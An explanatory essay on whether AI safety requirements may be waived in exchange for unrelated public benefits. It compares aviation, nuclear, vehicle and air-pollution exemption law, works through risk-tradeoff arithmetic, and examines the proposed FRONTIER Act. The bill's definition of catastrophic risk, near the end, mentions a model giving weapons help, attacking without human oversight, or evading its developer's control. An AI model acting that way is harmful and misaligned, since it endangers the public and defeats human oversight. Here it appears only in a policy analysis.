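# Trading AI safety requirements against unrelated public benefits in regulatory exemptions

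## What a safety exemption is and what it trades

A safety exemption, or waiver, allows a named party or class not to meet a safety requirement that still binds everyone else. Aviation, nuclear and vehicle regulators in the United States have been able to grant exemptions for decades, and some legislators now want similar exemptions to be available for AI. The applicant usually offers the public something in return, such as jobs, economic growth, scientific results or better health. Much of the dispute is about whether such benefits should count at all when the public gives up protection against a different harm.

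Suppose a law requires developers to test each new AI model before release, to find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The test takes four months. One developer asks the regulator for permission to skip it because drug laboratories are waiting to use the model to speed up medical research. If the regulator agrees, the public faces a somewhat higher risk of an attack and may get some medicines sooner.

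A safety requirement's target risk is the risk it exists to reduce, which here is an attack with a biological weapon. Reducing the target risk can increase other risks, which Wiener (1998) called countervailing risks. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener compared regulators with doctors, whose treatments sometimes injure the patient. Airbags are one of Wiener's examples. By early 1997, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, according to the US road-safety agency. In the developer's case, the countervailing risk is to patients who die during the four months of testing but would have lived if the drug had arrived earlier.

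An unrelated benefit is one of a kind that the waived requirement does not exist to protect. Jobs at the developer's new data centre are plainly unrelated to a weapons test. Earlier medicines are a harder case. They are unrelated because the test does not exist to speed up drug research, but if the test delays medicines and people die as a result, those deaths are also a countervailing risk. Wiener counts such losses. For example, a ban on asbestos may prevent cancers but also cause more road deaths, because asbestos is an ideal lining for car brakes. But Wiener treats these losses separately from the argument that regulation damages health by lowering people's incomes. An applicant therefore has good reason to present a benefit as medical rather than economic, and regulators should expect this.

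Whatever kind of benefit is promised, an exemption can be credited only with the part that would not occur, or would occur later, without it. This part is the additional benefit. The developer can claim credit for bringing drug research forward by four months, not for the drugs themselves, and for less than four months if the laboratories can use an older, tested model in the meantime. Harms are counted the same way. Workers who strip asbestos out of buildings risk injury, but Wiener notes that only the risk beyond what they would face in the jobs they would otherwise do counts against the clean-up.

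### An exemption leaves the rule standing

Companies that dislike a safety rule can ask for several things besides an exemption, including a change to the rule itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles exemptions and rule changes as separate petitions under the *General Rulemaking Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations. A company that wants the FAA to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation files a petition for rulemaking. A company that wants relief from a current regulation files a petition for exemption, naming the sections at issue and the extent of relief it seeks. The FAA normally publishes a summary of the exemption petition, usually allows 20 days for comments and puts its decision in a public docket. It can skip the notice for good cause, and one factor it considers in deciding whether to do so is whether granting the exemption would set a precedent.

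The FAA can also add safety requirements through a special condition, a regulation for one particular aircraft design that the agency issues when a novel feature leaves the existing standards inadequate. Applicants for AI waivers often argue that old rules do not fit a new product, but in aviation that argument can lead to extra requirements.

Repeal or amendment changes the rule for everybody. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced two proposed rules of this kind on July 1, 2026. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), one would drop the principle that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep the specific exposure limits, and the other would rework reactor licensing, oversight and siting. Chairman Ho Nieh said in the NRC's announcement that the licensing proposal "strips out rigid frameworks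 and unnecessary conservatism". NRC officials put the possible savings to the agency and the industry at up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). If the rules take effect, no reactor owner will have to show that its own project deserves the relief, and the old requirement will no longer be there for comparison.

An exemption makes it lawful for its holder not to comply with a rule. A delay is milder because it gives every company more time, and the duty still takes effect on the new date. When an agency declines to enforce a rule, a company that ignores the rule is still breaking the law, so a later head of the agency can decide to enforce it.

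Classification is easy to confuse with all of these. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a paper from August 2026, distinguishes using risk as a reason to regulate from using risk scores to decide how heavy the regulation should be, and adds that one law can do both. Where duties rise with risk, a product in a low class was never subject to the heavier duties and needs no exemption from them. But moving a product down a class can have the same practical effect as a waiver, without anyone having to name a public benefit.

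### Four legal tests

Laws that allow exemptions differ on how far a promised benefit can make up for lost safety. In a hypothetical case for comparing these laws, the untested model would cause ten extra deaths on average, and medicines arriving four months sooner would save forty people.

US aviation tests exemptions for equivalent safety and, separately, for public interest. Section 11.81 of the FAA's rules requires a petitioner to explain how the exemption "would benefit the public as a whole" and to show that it would not harm safety, or that it would keep safety at a level "at least equal to that provided by the rule". Passing one test does not make up for failing the other, so our developer's application would fail because of the ten deaths, despite the forty lives saved elsewhere. An unrelated benefit can justify a different way of reaching the same level of safety, such as close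 monitoring after release instead of a test before it, but not a lower level. The developer would have to show that monitoring would prevent as much harm as the test, which may be the hardest part of the application for a new AI model.

The aviation rule has weaknesses too. Section 11.81 governs what a petition must contain, and the statute, 49 U.S.C. 44701(f), requires only a finding that the exemption is in the public interest. The equal-safety language therefore comes from the FAA and is easier to change than an act of Congress. Under a separate provision of the Code of Federal Regulations, federal, state and local governments that operate certain aircraft can obtain relief to avoid an "undue economic burden" if the FAA certifies that their safety programme is effective.

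Nuclear law allows a safety gain to offset a safety loss. Under section 50.12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Specific exemptions*, the NRC may grant an exemption only if the law authorises it, if it poses no "undue risk to the public health and safety", and if it is consistent with the common defence and security. The applicant must also show at least one of six special circumstances. The fourth, in paragraph (a)(2)(iv), is a "benefit to the public health and safety that compensates for any decrease in safety". For example, a plant might skip an inspection that exposes its workers to more danger than it removes.

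An offer of jobs does not count under that clause. The forty patients might, because the words "public health and safety" do not on their face limit the benefit to protection from radiation. Anyone who copied the clause into an AI statute would have to decide which benefits count. If only protection from misuse of the model counts, the developer does not qualify. The developer has a case if the clause covers health in general, since forty lives outweigh ten, provided the remaining risk is not undue.

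The other special circumstances are looser. One covers hardship or costs well beyond those the NRC foresaw when it adopted the rule. Another covers any material circumstance that the NRC did not consider at the time, if an exemption would serve the public interest. Jobs or energy supply could count as such a circumstance, although the NRC's executive director must consult the Commission before granting an exemption on that ground alone. A different paragraph, on site work before a construction permit, explicitly allows the NRC to weigh environmental harm against the need for the plant's power and the costs of delay. The section therefore leaves some room for unrelated benefits despite its strict compensation clause, though the "undue risk" floor limits the damage from exemptions to the NRC's general requirements.

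A bounded trade goes further by accepting some loss of safety in return for a different kind of benefit. US vehicle law, in govinfo's *General exemptions*, allows an exemption that would ease the development of a low-emission vehicle if it does "not unreasonably lower the safety level of that vehicle", so a cleaner vehicle may offer slightly less crash protection. If an AI law had a similar clause for medical research, the forty lives the developer promises to save would get the application considered, and the decision would depend on whether ten extra deaths were an unreasonable loss. Officials who read "unreasonably" as setting a fixed ceiling would refuse any deaths above it, whatever the benefit. Officials who judged reasonableness by the public gain would accept more deaths as the promised benefit grew, so the clause would limit them very little.

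The vehicle statute adds firmer limits. On this ground, a manufacturer may sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in the United States in any 12 months, and each exemption lasts at most two years before renewal. Such caps suit cars because the harm grows roughly with the number on the road and regulators can learn from the first few thousand. They suit an exemption from a weapons test much less well, since one user could be enough to cause the harm. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) supports phased approvals for products such as drugs and vehicles, but makes an exception for extreme catastrophic risks, which it considers too devastating to wait for and learn from.

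Open balancing removes any fixed limit on acceptable risk. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill for a federal regulatory sandbox, would let firms try products under supervision with rules waived for a time. Agencies would consider "whether the potential benefits of the plan outweigh any" health and safety risk, and job creation would count as a benefit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts similar language into the safety duty itself, so a developer can meet the duty this way without an exemption. The developer's precautions are acceptable once a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage from one event.

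Let *r* be the extra deaths from the target risk, *h* the lives the exemption saves in other ways, and *b* all its other benefits. The aviation test requires *r* ≤ 0. The nuclear clause requires *h* ≥ *r*, if every life saved counts as the right kind of benefit. The vehicle ground requires *r* to stay below some ceiling. Open balancing requires only that *h* + *b* exceed *r*, so the developer could drop the medical claim and offer five thousand jobs instead, and the law would set no number of deaths above which the exemption had to be refused.

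A good argument for balancing is that a strict equal-safety test would refuse an exemption that saved thousands of people if it caused one extra death. Wiener argues that regulators should maximize the difference between the target risk they remove and the countervailing risk they create. His argument supports weighing *h* against *r*, but it gives no basis for deciding how many jobs are worth a death, because his calculation does not include jobs.

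Someone has to choose that rate of exchange. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries, treats weighing harms against benefits as a difficult normative trade-off that must be settled before anyone can call a level of risk acceptable. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski warned that risk regulation can present policy decisions as technical ones, and that it typically assumes people will adopt a technology despite its harms. Both concerns apply when an agency finds that "benefits outweigh risks". Such a finding may look like a measurement even when an official has simply preferred one good to another.

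### Which AI requirements there are to waive

At the end of 2026 the United States has no general federal statute on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, but some states have passed their own laws. California's Senate Bill 53 is already in force. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this law companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. California's requirements include published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. A similar Illinois law starts at about the same time. It differs mainly in requiring independent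 audits, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* (IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) dates the first of these annual audits to 2028.

These laws would leave our developer little to seek an exemption from, since they mostly require disclosure and do not make release depend on passing a state test. A waiver would mainly deprive the public of information. The developer could keep its framework unpublished, or officials could learn of an incident late or never. That loss is harder to estimate than the loss from a skipped test, because officials would also need the missing reports to judge the next application.

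Requirements that must be met before a product reaches users are more common elsewhere. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks. These rules take effect in stages.

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI-based medical devices before sale, and state licensing laws determine who may prescribe drugs. govinfo's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* bars anyone from selling a new vehicle unless it meets the applicable safety standards and carries a certification, apart from the exemptions the law provides. Financial rules focus more on protecting customers than on physical safety. A US lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific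 reasons, even when a model made the decision.

Governments also set rules for their own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its likely effects. High-impact AI includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety.

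## How risk-tradeoff analysis weighs an exemption

When a company asks a regulator to waive one of these requirements, someone has to compare the harm the requirement prevents with the harm it causes. Graham and Wiener set out a method for such comparisons in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies on health and the environment. They wrote mainly for officials considering new rules, so their method needs some adjustment to fit exemption requests.

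### Four kinds of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener sort tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of risk | **Risk offset.** A ban on one sweetener suspected of causing cancer sends consumers to another under the same suspicion. | **Risk transfer.** Recycling lead batteries exposes smelter workers and their neighbours to lead. |
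| Different type of risk | **Risk substitution.** A flame retardant in children's pyjamas prevents burns but may cause cancer. | **Risk transformation.** Fuel-economy rules cut pollution but lead to smaller cars, which protect people less in a crash. |

These examples all appear in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002), a critique of the method. The examples also show that the boundaries are loose, since many people who breathe car exhaust also ride in cars.

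AI safety tests can fall into different categories. If a hospital has to test a diagnostic model before using it, the test protects patients from wrong diagnoses but delays help for patients with the same illness, so most of the risk stays within one group. The biological-weapons test in the earlier example involves a transformation, because it protects everyone from an attack but harms the sick by delaying medicines.

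The box doesn't show how large either risk is. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of the book, reports its finding that the cancer risk from traces of chemicals in fish is minute compared with the heart disease risk people avoid by eating fish instead of fattier food. In another of the book's cases, cutting the chlorine in drinking water would lower a cancer risk but probably do more harm through waterborne disease.

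Graham and Wiener want officials to look for "risk-superior" options, which lower both the target risk and the countervailing risk, before they accept a trade. For example, a waterworks can filter out organic matter before adding chlorine, so that fewer carcinogens form and the chlorine still kills microbes. Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments can reduce AI risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, mainly by building up expertise, information and legal powers before they need them. A regulator with more testers might finish a four-month test in one month, which would remove most of an applicant's case for a waiver without reducing safety.

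### Reversing the comparison

An official judging a new rule estimates how much of the target risk it would remove and how much countervailing risk it would add. An exemption raises the target risk again and reduces the countervailing risk, which here is the loss of benefits that the rule prevents. Under this method, the official should grant the exemption only if the benefits it allows are larger than the risk it adds.

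An exemption also reverses which risk falls on the people left out of the decision. Graham and Wiener blame many bad tradeoffs on "omitted voice", where an organised group persuades a regulator to protect it and the countervailing risk falls on people who take no part in the discussion. With an exemption, the organised group is the applicant. It can speak for the patients waiting for its product as well as for its shareholders, and it usually supplies the figures on the benefits. The people exposed to the extra target risk may never learn that it applied.

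The comparison for a single exemption needs five numbers:

*net benefit = (claimed benefit × share lost or delayed by the rule × share not obtainable otherwise) − (added probability of harm × size of harm)*

Suppose a company says its product would save 1,000 lives a year, and a mandatory test would delay it by three months. The product would save 250 people in that time, but other products would save three-quarters of them anyway, so skipping the test would save only 62.5 lives. Skipping it would also add a 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that kills 100,000 people, or 100 expected deaths. The exemption would therefore cause 37.5 more expected deaths than it prevents. It would break even if the added chance were 1 in 1,600, which is 62.5 divided by 100,000.

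The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Lives saved | Expected deaths | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 100 | −37.5 |
| The product saves 500 lives a year | 31.25 | 100 | −68.75 |
| The test takes six months | 125 | 100 | +25 |
| Nobody can get the benefit elsewhere | 250 | 100 | +150 |
| The added chance is 1 in 100 | 62.5 | 1,000 | −937.5 |
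| The added chance is 1 in 10,000 | 62.5 | 10 | +52.5 |
| The event would kill 1 million | 62.5 | 1,000 | −937.5 |

Once the claimed benefit and the length of the delay are known, the benefit of an exemption has an upper limit. Even if every patient depended on this product, the delay would cause at most 250 deaths, and an added chance of mass death above 1 in 400 would outweigh them. That chance is much harder to estimate. Medical records can show roughly how many patients have no alternative treatment, but nobody has observed 1,600 releases of a new kind of AI model to see whether one of them causes mass death. Two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, which in this example is enough to turn a clear gain into a very large loss.

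The length of exposure also matters. If the company never runs the test, the exemption brings the benefits forward by three months, but the added risk lasts for as long as people use the product. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 chance is an annual one. Over five years, it would amount to about 500 expected deaths, against the same 62.5 lives saved. If the regulator instead only postpones the test, so that the company sells the product during the three months of testing and withdraws it if it fails, the expected deaths fall to 25, for a net gain of 37.5 lives. Postponement would not limit the risk in this way for an AI model whose weights anyone can download, because the company could not withdraw the copies already in circulation.

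Multiplying probability by deaths treats 100 certain deaths as equal to a 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. Many people would reject that, and the method fails for human extinction. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that adding up the value of everyone alive leaves out all the people who would have lived later. Economists' models that weigh growth against extinction risk try to include that loss. Livermore thinks the larger problem is institutional. The White House reviews the costs and benefits of rules that agencies propose, but not of an agency's decision to do nothing. An exemption lies between the two, because the agency acts by withdrawing a protection.

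Preventing a catastrophe can also count as a benefit. Winter and Bullock note that a powerful AI system might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. The formula can include such a benefit, but the applicant would still have to show how much a few months' delay changes the chance of preventing the catastrophe.

### Turning money into lives

Many applicants offer economic growth or jobs, which can't be added directly to a total measured in lives. Economists have two ways of converting these benefits into lives, and the results differ by about a factor of ten.

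The usual conversion uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Rethinking the Value of Life* gives the example of a worker who wants at least $100 to accept an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death. If 100,000 such workers each received $100, the payments would total $10 million and one worker would probably die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. At that rate, $1 billion in extra income counts as 100 lives, although no lives have been saved and the figure measures only how much people value the money.

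The other conversion rests on the claim that an expensive safety rule can cause real deaths by making people poorer, since they have less to spend on things like medical care, better food and safer housing. "Richer Is Safer" (1980), an essay by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, linked greater wealth with better health, and later writers concluded that expensive rules could kill in this way. Health-health analysis compares these deaths with the lives a rule saves. If a rule costs more per life saved than the loss of income that causes one death, it kills more people than it saves.

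Estimates of that cutoff have risen a great deal. Rascoff and Revesz cite a 1999 paper by Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi that put it at $15 million. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi 2017) describes two ways to derive the cutoff. Researchers can directly observe how mortality changes with income, or they can use economic theory, usually by dividing the value of a statistical life by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on reducing risk. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million and people spend a tenth of each extra dollar on safety and health, the cutoff is $100 million. The Mercatus Center, which published the paper, reported a cutoff of $99.3 million. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi 2021) gives a range for 2019 that starts at $83.1 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million.

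Inflation explains only a small part of the increase. $1 billion in regulatory costs would cause about 67 deaths by the 1999 figure but about nine by the 2021 midpoint, so the argument against costly rules is now much weaker, even if its logic is sound. The company in the example was 37.5 lives short. To make up the difference with extra income, it would need $375 million at $10 million a life, but about $4.1 billion if it had to show that the income would prevent deaths. An official counting deaths should use the larger sum. Applying both conversions to the same money would count it twice.

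Critics doubt that the link between income and mortality is causal. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that much of the case rests on correlation. Good health may raise income, or other conditions, including some that regulation provides, may improve both. Broughel and Viscusi reply with possible mechanisms and more recent evidence, but both of their methods assume that changes in income alter mortality. Severe poverty probably shortens lives, but that is weak support for applying the same mortality figure to every dollar a rule costs, regardless of who loses it.

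A 1992 dispute shows why the argument appeals to opponents of regulation. The White House budget office held up a workplace health rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, arguing that the rule would lower workers' incomes and so make them less healthy. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics", and the budget office backed down within days of a Senate hearing. According to Rascoff and Revesz, Congress's General Accounting Office concluded that the budget office had used health-health analysis to get around a legal ban on weighing costs against benefits, and had also done the analysis badly.

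Some judges have been more receptive to this argument. The Clean Air Act does not let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards. In a 2001 case on those standards, Justice Stephen Breyer accepted this but wrote separately that a rule "likely to cause more harm to health than it prevents" does not protect public health. He applied this reasoning to economic damage as well as to direct side effects. Under a law that allows only health to be considered, an applicant for an AI waiver could similarly argue that lost income leads to deaths.

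### The claim that AI rules kill

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, has already used the income argument against AI rules. In *Important question*, it responded to a draft White House memo on how federal agencies should manage their own use of AI, urging agencies to estimate how many deaths their AI rules would cause by lowering incomes.

The essay's worked example is a rule that costs $1 billion now and saves 50 lives in five years. The essay counts one death for every $75 million of cost, or about 13 deaths. It then assumes that $750 million of the cost would otherwise have been invested and grown at 7 per cent a year, and that the income loss needed to cause one death grows by 2 per cent a year. After about ten years, according to the essay, the deaths caused by the rule cancel out the 50 lives it saved.

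Those inputs do not seem to produce that date. After ten years at 7 per cent, the lost investment is worth about $1.5 billion. Adding the $250 million in lost consumption and dividing by a threshold that has risen to about $91 million gives 19 deaths. By this method, the total reaches 50 only after about 33 years, and only if investors spend none of the returns before then. The essay gives no other calculation that would produce an earlier date.

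The starting figure also slightly favors the argument, because the $75 million threshold is below the range that Broughel and Viscusi published. Using their midpoint would reduce the initial deaths from 13 to about nine. The number of deaths also depends on whose income falls. The essay mentions employees, customers and shareholders, but a wealthy shareholder who loses $10,000 is unlikely to give up medical care, while a poor customer facing higher prices might.

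The essay doesn't estimate what the draft memo or any other AI rule would cost, so it doesn't answer its own question. It also acknowledges that many AI rules "never save any lives at all because that is not their intended purpose", but still counts the deaths from their cost. That is consistent if the aim is only to count deaths, but a rule against discrimination by lending software, for example, would then count only as a loss, because the calculation leaves out fair treatment. And if lower incomes cause deaths, so do the financial losses from a large cyberattack, and a rule that prevents the attack should be counted as saving those lives.

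### Side-benefits and the mercury rule

Rascoff and Revesz make a broader version of that last objection. They accept that regulation has harmful side effects but argue that risk-tradeoff analysis covers only these and omits the helpful ones. Limits on carbon monoxide from cars, for instance, were meant to clean the air, but they also made exhaust fumes in a closed garage less deadly. Accidental deaths of this kind fell by half between 1970 and 1987, although growth in population and traffic would have led analysts to expect them to double. Measures against greenhouse gases often reduce ordinary air pollution too. One study they cite found that a tax of $25 per ton of carbon would bring $13 to $14 per ton in such benefits.

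Graham and Wiener thought side-benefits were less common than side-harms. They argued that organised groups have a reason to push risks onto others, while no comparable force produces unplanned benefits. Officials who noticed such a benefit would try to get political credit for it or trim it from the rule. Rascoff and Revesz answer that this account covers only transfers and transformations, where the risk moves to different people. They add that a lobby group might look for side-benefits to recruit allies, and that officials often cannot remove them. For example, a limit on sulphur dioxide from power plants may reduce greenhouse gases whether or not anyone wants it to. Rascoff and Revesz have the stronger argument, because even if side-benefits were rarer than side-harms, that would be no reason to leave out the ones an analyst finds.

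The same rule should apply to exemptions. A company that counts the patients harmed by a delay should also count the test's other effects. Suppose the weapons test would also reveal that the model recommends dangerous doses, and fixing this would save 20 lives. The exemption in the worked example would then save 42.5 lives instead of 62.5, and the break-even added risk would fall from 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 2,350.

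Side-benefits have caused the most trouble in US air-pollution law, where lawyers and economists call them co-benefits. In 2012 the EPA limited mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 43*, a podcast that presents the case against co-benefits, notes that the measurable benefits of reducing mercury came to only $4 million to $6 million a year, against costs of $9.6 billion. Most of the benefits the EPA counted came from the same equipment also removing fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. *Co-benefits and regulatory impact analysis*, by Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, examines every major Clean Air Act rule from 1997 to 2019 and finds that co-benefits were pivotal to the quantified net benefit in nearly half of cases.

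Opponents say that counting co-benefits lets an agency justify almost anything, because it only has to find a large benefit, however remote from the problem at hand, and need not ask whether a cheaper measure would achieve the same thing. The question about cheaper measures is a good one, and it corresponds to the "share not obtainable otherwise" in the formula. The mercury rule should get no credit for removing particles that another rule would remove anyway. But if no other rule would remove them, the people who avoid a heart attack benefit just as much as they would from a rule aimed at particles.

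In 2024 the EPA tightened the mercury rule, including by setting stricter limits on particles and requiring continuous monitoring of them (Hart-Curran, *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, 2026). Plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, also had to meet the stricter mercury limit that applied to other coal plants, according to *EPA Weakened Mercury Emissions Standards for Oil- and Coal- Fired Power Plants* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026). The particle limit was officially a way to control toxic metals such as arsenic and lead, and the final repeal treats the particles as a "surrogate" for those metals (EPA, 2026).

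President Trump exempted nearly a third of the country's coal-fired plants from the 2024 air emissions rule by proclamation, and environmental groups sued. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the 2024 changes for everyone. The government then argued that the repeal had made the lawsuit moot, according to Mealey's *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (2026).

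The EPA (2026) promised in a fact sheet that the changes would lower compliance costs by $670 million, making heating, transport and utilities cheaper for Americans. But the agency found that the changes would not affect retail electricity prices, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. In its impact analysis, the EPA listed heart attacks, strokes, asthma and lung cancer among the effects of breathing particles, but said it "did not quantify or monetize" any of them. A spokesperson replied that the 2012 limits remain in force and have protected the public for years. That may be true, but it doesn't address how many more lives the 2024 limits would have saved. Because the agency put a dollar figure on the savings but not on the added illness, readers of its analysis cannot work out whether the repeal does more good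 than harm.

In an EPA press release on the repeal of the 2024 rule, Ben Lieberman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute fairly criticized the agency for declining to quantify any benefits from the tighter mercury limits. But the institute's writers apply different standards in the two debates. When they argue against AI rules, they count deaths that might result years later from lower investment. Lieberman judged the mercury rule only by its mercury benefits, leaving out those from reduced particle pollution.

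Fine particles also have their own national standard. The EPA asked a federal appeals court to throw out the tighter version adopted in 2024, partly because the agency's previous leaders had not considered costs to business. The court unanimously refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). The standard survives for now, which helps those who want regulators to deal with particles directly. It also means analysts must be careful not to attribute to the mercury rule reductions that the particle standard would cause anyway.

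The dispute makes it hard for many supporters of AI waivers to be consistent. If they say that cleaner air is irrelevant to a mercury rule, they will struggle to argue that jobs or faster drug research are relevant to a weapons test. Those who favor counting co-benefits have the opposite problem if they want regulators to ignore an applicant's unrelated benefits, but they can still insist that the benefits be additional and that someone count the harms as carefully as the benefits.

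### When the gains and risks fall on different people

Even a complete calculation can leave out who gains and who is put at risk. Suppose the added chance of an attack in the worked example is 1 in 10,000. The exemption then saves 62.5 lives and causes 10 expected deaths, so it appears worthwhile. But the people it saves are patients who need the product, while an attack could kill healthy people in another country who have never heard of the company. Many people think that a benefit to one person does not justify a government in endangering another.

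Standard cost-benefit analysis sets this problem aside. The Center on Global Energy Policy says analysts first decide who has "standing", meaning whose benefits and costs count. An agency that counted only its own country's residents would miss much of the harm from a pandemic. Analysts then usually add up the gains and losses and ignore their distribution, reasoning that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But the analysis does not require the winners to pay, and people who die cannot be compensated.

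Economists often derive the value of a statistical life from the extra pay received by workers who knew something about a job's dangers and took it anyway. Someone exposed to an untested model is not paid for the risk and has no chance to refuse it. A value based on workers' pay may therefore understate the compensation that person would need to accept the risk.

Defenders of exemptions can reply that refusing one also puts people at risk without their consent. Patients who die during a three-month delay for testing never agreed to the test. Some philosophers answer that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but this is less convincing when the law keeps a treatment off the market, because the government is then doing more than failing to prevent deaths.

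Another defence looks at each person's chances in advance. If everyone had the same chance of needing the medicine and the same chance of dying in an attack, people who cared only about their own survival would accept 10 expected deaths to save 62.5 lives. This assumption of equal chances roughly holds for many road-safety rules, since most people travel by road. It is much less plausible for a medicine that only patients in rich countries can afford, when the added risk is a pandemic that could reach anyone.

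*A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) blames users' biases for many of the faults critics find in the method, and argues that it need not be utilitarian and can be used with Kantian values. One could, for instance, give extra weight to deaths among people who neither agreed to a risk nor stood to gain from it. A weight of 6.25 would make the exemption with 10 expected deaths break even, and a higher weight would rule it out. Someone would have to choose the weight, just as they would have to choose the exchange rate between jobs and deaths. Esty, who strongly favours risk analysis, accepts that such choices are political but would still want officials to set out the comparison, because otherwise they make the same trade in a way no one can check.

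Consent is easier to obtain when the people at risk are also the people who benefit. A regulator could let patients choose an untested diagnostic tool after a doctor has explained the danger, just as volunteers in a drug trial accept a risk they have been told about. This is impossible when the risk extends to the general public, as with a pandemic, because a few patients cannot consent for everyone else.

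## The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against catastrophic risk

In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which covers companies that train the most capable AI models. Under the bill, a company's precautions would be judged by whether the benefits of its model outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk. The people exposed to that risk would have no part in the comparison.

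The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to its energy and science committees on July 23. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's four cosponsors, was pushing for a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December.

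### What goes on each side of the scale

The test in the bill's first definition requires whoever applies it to consider the probability and magnitude of both a model's "anticipated benefits" and its catastrophic risks.

The House bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model. The first is giving someone help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available. The second is carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

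The test adds up small benefits but ignores harms below these thresholds, however many occur. If a model's bad medical advice killed 30 people a month in separate incidents, those deaths would not count as risk, while every patient the model helped could count as a benefit.

The bill does not define benefits. A developer could presumably count faster drug research, but it is unclear whether it could also count its own profits, jobs at its data centres or a military advantage over China. The bill also does not specify whether benefits to foreigners count, although a pandemic would kill them too. Nor does it set a period over which to weigh benefits against risks. A model might be on sale for only a year before a better one replaces it, but a discovery or weapon made with it could save or take lives for decades.

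The bill does not limit a developer to counting the benefits a new model adds, so the developer could claim credit for everything its customers do with the model, even where an older one would do nearly as well.

The test also compares total benefits with the remaining risk, so a model can pass even when another precaution would be worth adding. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives and cause 900 expected deaths, and a cheap filter would cut the deaths to 100. The model passes without the filter. A sensible regulator would still require it, but the definition gives a verifier no clear grounds to do so.

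### Who applies the test

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | An auditor checks that the company follows its own safety framework |
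| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A licensed verifier judges whether the company's precautions pass the benefits test |

An outsider therefore applies the test only in the top tier. A company with $4 billion in revenue would write its own safety framework, decide under that framework whether to release a model, and hire an auditor to confirm that it had followed the framework. Federal regulations would set the framework's minimum contents, but the bill's list of those contents covers risks and does not mention benefits.

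The bill calls the verifiers independent verification organisations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license each one after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its assessment plan is adequate. Each very large developer would retain a licensed verifier, which would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months.

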